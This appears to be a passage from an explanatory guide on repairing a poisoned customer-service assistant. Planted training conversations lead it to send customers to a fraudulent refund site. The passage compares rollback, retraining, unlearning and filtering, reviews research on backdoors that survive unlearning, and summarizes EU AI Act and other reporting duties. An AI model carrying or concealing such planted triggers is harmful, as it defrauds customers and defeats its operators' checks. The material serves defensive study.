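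Each step depends on something the retailer kept or prepared before the phone rang:

| Step | What the retailer must already have | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Full replies, logged with the account, time and version | Staff can't tell whether the assistant wrote the address |
| Limit functions | A separate switch for each function and a list of approved links | The only option is to shut down the whole assistant |
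| Preserve evidence | Storage that the assistant's administrators can't alter, and a way to pause deletion | Routine clean-up or a dishonest employee may erase the first cases |
| Find the cause | Old versions, dated copies of the store and memory, and a contributor's name for each training example | Staff can see that something changed but not what |
| Roll back | The complete previous release, tested recently | Staff have to rebuild an old version under pressure |
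| Notify | Contact details that staff can match to conversations | The retailer can only put a notice on its website |
| Repair | The training data, scripts and settings | Retraining may produce a different model for unrelated reasons |
| Test the repair | The regression set, its earlier results and the failed conversations | Nobody can show that the fault has gone |

A builder that only calls a supplier's model can confirm the fault, limit its product's functions and save its own records. It should ask the supplier the same day to keep the request logs, because the supplier may delete them on its own schedule. If the fault is in the supplier's weights, the builder can switch to an earlier named version, if one is still available, or to another supplier.

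### Four ways to repair the model

Version 6 is safe but old, so the retailer still has to repair version 7 or replace it.

| Repair | Typical time | Main cost | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier version | Hours | Loses every later improvement | Older faults, and poisoned notes or documents |
| Retrain without the suspect data | About a week, with the release tests | Computing and staff time | Poison that nobody identified |
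| Targeted unlearning | Days, with the release tests | Specialist work, and possible damage to good answers | Some or all of the planted behaviour |
| Block the bad output | Minutes | Blocks some harmless answers | The planted behaviour, in any form the filter doesn't recognize |

Blocking works well against a web address because a program can compare every link with a list. It works less well if the model gives a phone number instead, or tells the customer to search for a company by name. The retailer should use blocking to protect customers until the proper repair is finished.

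Retraining is the best repair for a small fine-tuning set, but staff have to decide how much data is suspect. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that retraining from scratch fails if some of the poison is still in the data, because the new model will learn the trigger too. The 60 conversations that name the site may not be all the poisoned ones. If the worker wrote 220 conversations altogether, removing them all would discard up to 160 good ones, or 0.3% of the training set, but it would also remove any poison that sends customers to a second site nobody has noticed. If the worker was using colleagues' accounts, the retailer would have to drop the contractor's whole file of 10,000.

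### Whether unlearning removes poisoned behaviour

Unlearning means adjusting a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples. If it worked reliably, a developer that found 250 poisoned documents in its pretraining data could avoid repeating months of training.

The evidence so far is discouraging. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers use the word "unlearning" too loosely, explains that poison is a hard test because most unlearning aims to stop a model from reproducing particular text, while an attacker wants to change how the model behaves. A model could lose the ability to recite any of the 60 conversations and still send customers to the site. The paper reports that Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) gave existing unlearning methods exactly the poisoned samples to forget, and that the methods often failed to remove the planted behaviour across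 several kinds of attack and model.

Results on image classifiers are less uniform. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on poisoned models, again assuming that the owner had already found the poison, and concluded that success varied significantly with the type and setting of the attack. In one test, an attacker had mislabeled some of the training images, and one method could no longer preserve the model's ordinary accuracy when the number of images to unlearn rose from 2,500 to 5,000. Builders usually know less about the poison than these tests assumed. Schoepf and Foster designed their method for cases where only part of the poison is known, and report an average accuracy loss of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on.

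Newer methods for language models approach the same problem differently. *DUP* (2025) first flags examples with a high anomaly score, then trains a small set of extra weights to move a "student" model's predictions on those examples as far as possible from a "teacher" model's. A second term in the loss protects the student's accuracy on clean text. The method is limited by how accurately it flags poisoned examples, and moving the model away from a bad answer doesn't train it to give the right one. *RapidUn* (2025) addresses this second problem by pairing each poisoned prompt with the correct response. The retailer could do the same by writing 60 good answers about bank transfers.

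An attacker can also poison the unlearning itself. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) describes how someone who performs the unlearning can make the model seem to have forgotten the material but still produce it when a trigger is present. If a supplier says it has cleaned a model, the retailer would still need to test it as thoroughly as any other model from outside.

Unlearning makes little sense for 50,000 conversations. The retailer has to identify the poison whether it unlearns or retrains, and retraining on so few conversations is affordable and more dependable. Unlearning is more attractive when the poison is in a base model, which could cost millions to retrain, but the retailer can usually choose another base model instead.

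Whichever repair it uses, the retailer should test the model with wording that the repair didn't include. *RapidUn* keeps some families of triggers out of the training data and uses them only in tests. It also counts words typical of the poisoned answers, so a reply that makes the same false offer in a new sentence can still count as a failure. The retailer's staff could write 300 refund requests that refer to bank transfers in different ways, then check the replies for the site's address, unfamiliar phone numbers and requests for card details. If all 300 replies are clean, the failure rate on such requests is probably below 1%. The repaired model should then go through the full release gate.

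### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest duties fall on providers of high-risk systems. A provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A system is high-risk if it is used for a listed purpose, such as hiring, education or law enforcement, or is a safety component of certain regulated products.

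An assistant that answers questions about parcels and refunds is almost certainly not high-risk. One that gives advice about gas is harder to classify. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, a system used only for user assistance isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A chat window on a shop's website is probably still outside the rules because it isn't part of the hob. If a manufacturer built the same model into a hob to decide whether the burner was safe to light, the manufacturer would have to consider much more carefully whether the system was high-risk.

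According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control poisoning attacks on the training data or on pre-trained components. The article sets no error rates or required tests. A provider could use hashes, screens, trigger scans or some combination, and would have to argue that its choice suited the risk. Under the 2026 amendment, a high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

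Article 15 also covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. Providers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes such a loop as a cycle in which a model's outputs change the data it later receives. The 41 fraudulent answers in the retailer's training pool would have created such a loop. Whether a fraudulent address counts as a "biased" output is debatable, but the poisoning rule would apply to a high-risk system anyway.

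Under Article 72, providers must have a plan for collecting and analyzing data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life. The amendment removed the Commission's power to impose a standard template for these plans. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance that includes a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

Article 73 covers serious incidents: deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. Suppose a poisoned hiring system starts rejecting applicants from one ethnic group. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider must report this to the national authority as soon as it establishes that the system probably caused the harm, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a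 disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The first report may be incomplete.

After reporting, the provider must investigate and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could affect later findings about the cause. A provider that overwrites a poisoned model without keeping a copy could therefore break the law while trying to fix the problem. If the same company or group made both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, the report usually goes to the EU's AI Office, which can order the company to keep data and documents.

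The amendment moved the start of Article 15 and the rest of the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the delay covers only Chapter III of the Act. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, so formally they have applied since August 2026. However, the definition of a high-risk system is in Chapter III, and until it applies it is hard to see whom those two articles could bind. Given this uncertainty, a cautious provider would start keeping records now.

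Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption spares companies from reworking old products, but it also gives them a reason to release systems before the deadline and then avoid significant redesigns, even those that would improve safety.

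Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since 2 August 2025, though they have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Article 53 requires them to document the model, give information to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as a systemic risk, must also test them with hostile inputs, protect them against cyberattacks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The retailer doesn't take on these duties by fine-tuning. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set the usual threshold for this at a third of the computing used to train the original model, and fine-tuning on 50,000 conversations needs a tiny fraction of that.

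The amended Act also strengthens the position of a company that builds a high-risk system from someone else's parts. The company must have a written agreement with its supplier about the information, technical access and help it needs to comply, and the Act now lists failure to make one among the grounds for a fine. Free, open-source tools are exempt, except for general-purpose models. A builder whose product isn't high-risk has to negotiate for the same help.

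### Other laws and voluntary standards

For the retailer, older laws matter more than the AI Act. If an intruder obtained customers' personal data, the retailer would normally have 72 hours to tell the data protection authority under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Every US state also has a law on notifying people of data breaches. These laws may not cover a customer who types her card number into a stranger's website, so the retailer needs legal advice on the first day.

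The new US state laws on AI incidents apply to a few large developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. Both laws mainly address catastrophic harm, so an incident involving a fraudulent refund site wouldn't count.

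The UK's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, and ETSI EN 304 223, the European baseline standard developed from it, are both voluntary. A customer can make either binding by writing it into a contract. Following a standard creates a legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act only if the EU has listed that standard in its Official Journal for that purpose. Otherwise, following the standard is only useful as evidence of care.

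| Rule | Who it applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Binding, in practice probably from the same dates |
| AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Developers of general-purpose models | Binding since August 2025 |
| GDPR breach notice | Any organisation that decides how to use personal data | Binding since 2018 |
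| California's frontier AI law | Developers of the largest models | Binding since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Binding from January 2027 |
| UK code of practice | Anyone who adopts it | Voluntary |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Anyone who adopts it | Voluntary |
| NSA and NCSC guidance | Anyone who adopts it | Voluntary |

### Changes agreed in advance

Rules that require approval for every significant change are awkward for a product that its maker retrains each quarter. Since December 2022, US law has let the maker of a medical device ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make the planned changes without a new application.

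FDA guidance from December 2024 divides a plan for an AI device into three parts. Take a program that looks for signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays:

1. The description of modifications says what will change, such as retraining the program on images from two new types of scanner.
2. The modification protocol says how. It covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the maker will release the update and tell users.
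3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including how one could affect another.

If the retrained program misses a pass mark, the maker can't release it under the plan. A change outside the plan, such as looking for lung cancer as well, may need a new application. The guidance isn't binding, but a maker that departs from its authorised plan can end up selling an unauthorised device. The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning. Changes the provider set out in its original assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't trigger a new assessment.

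The retailer could write its own plan without a regulator. The plan might allow quarterly fine-tuning on data from approved contributors if the new version passes the release gate and the previous version stays ready to restore. Giving the assistant power to issue refunds would fall outside the plan and need a separate decision. The plan wouldn't have stopped the poisoned version 7, whose data came from an approved contractor and which passed every test. Approving a process in advance means relying on its tests to catch faults in future versions. But the plan would have guaranteed that version 6 was ready to restore on 31 March.

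### Whether such rules improve safety

The main argument for compulsory reporting, given in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), is that it can warn authorities of harmful patterns early and make providers accountable. One shop sees only 41 bad conversations and one dishonest worker, but if four of the contractor's clients reported similar cases, an authority could connect them and warn the other clients. Companies have little reason to volunteer such reports, since reporting embarrasses them and mostly benefits others.

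We can't yet tell from the AI Act whether this works, because its high-risk rules haven't started in practice. The best evidence comes from other fields. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied California workplaces chosen at random for safety inspections. Injury rates fell by 9.4% compared with similar workplaces that weren't inspected, and the researchers found no sign of lost jobs. The inspectors could see the machinery and issue fines, so the result is stronger evidence for enforced rules than for written plans.

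Reporting duties alone have done worse. US hospitals must track harm to patients to take part in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. In 2012, the health department's inspector general found that hospitals' incident-reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the harm to Medicare patients, partly because staff didn't recognize events as reportable. Mistakes by an AI assistant are often harder to recognize than an event like a patient's fall.

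EU lawmakers have accepted part of the argument about paperwork. In the 2026 amendment, they say that late standards and slow national preparations made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Commission's guidance on incident reporting was due by 2 August 2025, but officials were still consulting on a draft that November. A company preparing for the original start date would have been writing documents before officials had finished explaining the requirements. Lawyers at White & Case say the extra time doesn't materially reduce the work.

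That is a good argument against starting before the standards are ready, but a weaker one against the duties themselves. Even without those duties, the retailer would have needed most of a monitoring plan's records on 31 March. Inspectors could test whether a company's records are usable by choosing an old release at random and asking the company to restore it that afternoon, or by naming a contributor and asking which models were trained on that person's work.
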